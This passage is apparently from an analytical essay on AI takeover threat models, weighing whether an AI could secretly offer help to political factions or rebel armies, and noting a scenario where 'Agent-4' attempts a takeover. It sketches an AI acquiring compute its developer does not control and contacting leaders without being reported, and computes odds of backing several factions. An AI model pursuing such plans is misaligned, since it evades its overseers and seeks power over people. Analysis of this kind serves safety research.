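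An AI's freedom to choose also depends on how people use it. Companies decide which customers get a model and what it may do for them, and a model that answers questions for a campaign can't switch to working for a rebel army. To approach factions on its own, it would need computing power that its developer doesn't control and a way to contact leaders without being reported. Every offer would be risky, because a leader who turned it down could publish it, and a faction that learned of offers to its rival would trust the AI less.

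The AI's offers also lose value quickly, because the best model seldom stays the best for long, and a faction that waits may get equally good help from a supplier that sets no conditions. Agent-4 faces this problem in the scenario and decides to act even though a takeover would probably fail, because the United States has far more computing power and will soon have a much better model.

Losing factions are likely to be the most willing to accept strange terms from an AI. If it helps ten factions and raises each one's chance of winning from 20% to 23%, it should expect two or three of them to win. In the other seven or eight cases, the winner takes over the defeated side's computers and has good reason to find out what was running on them.
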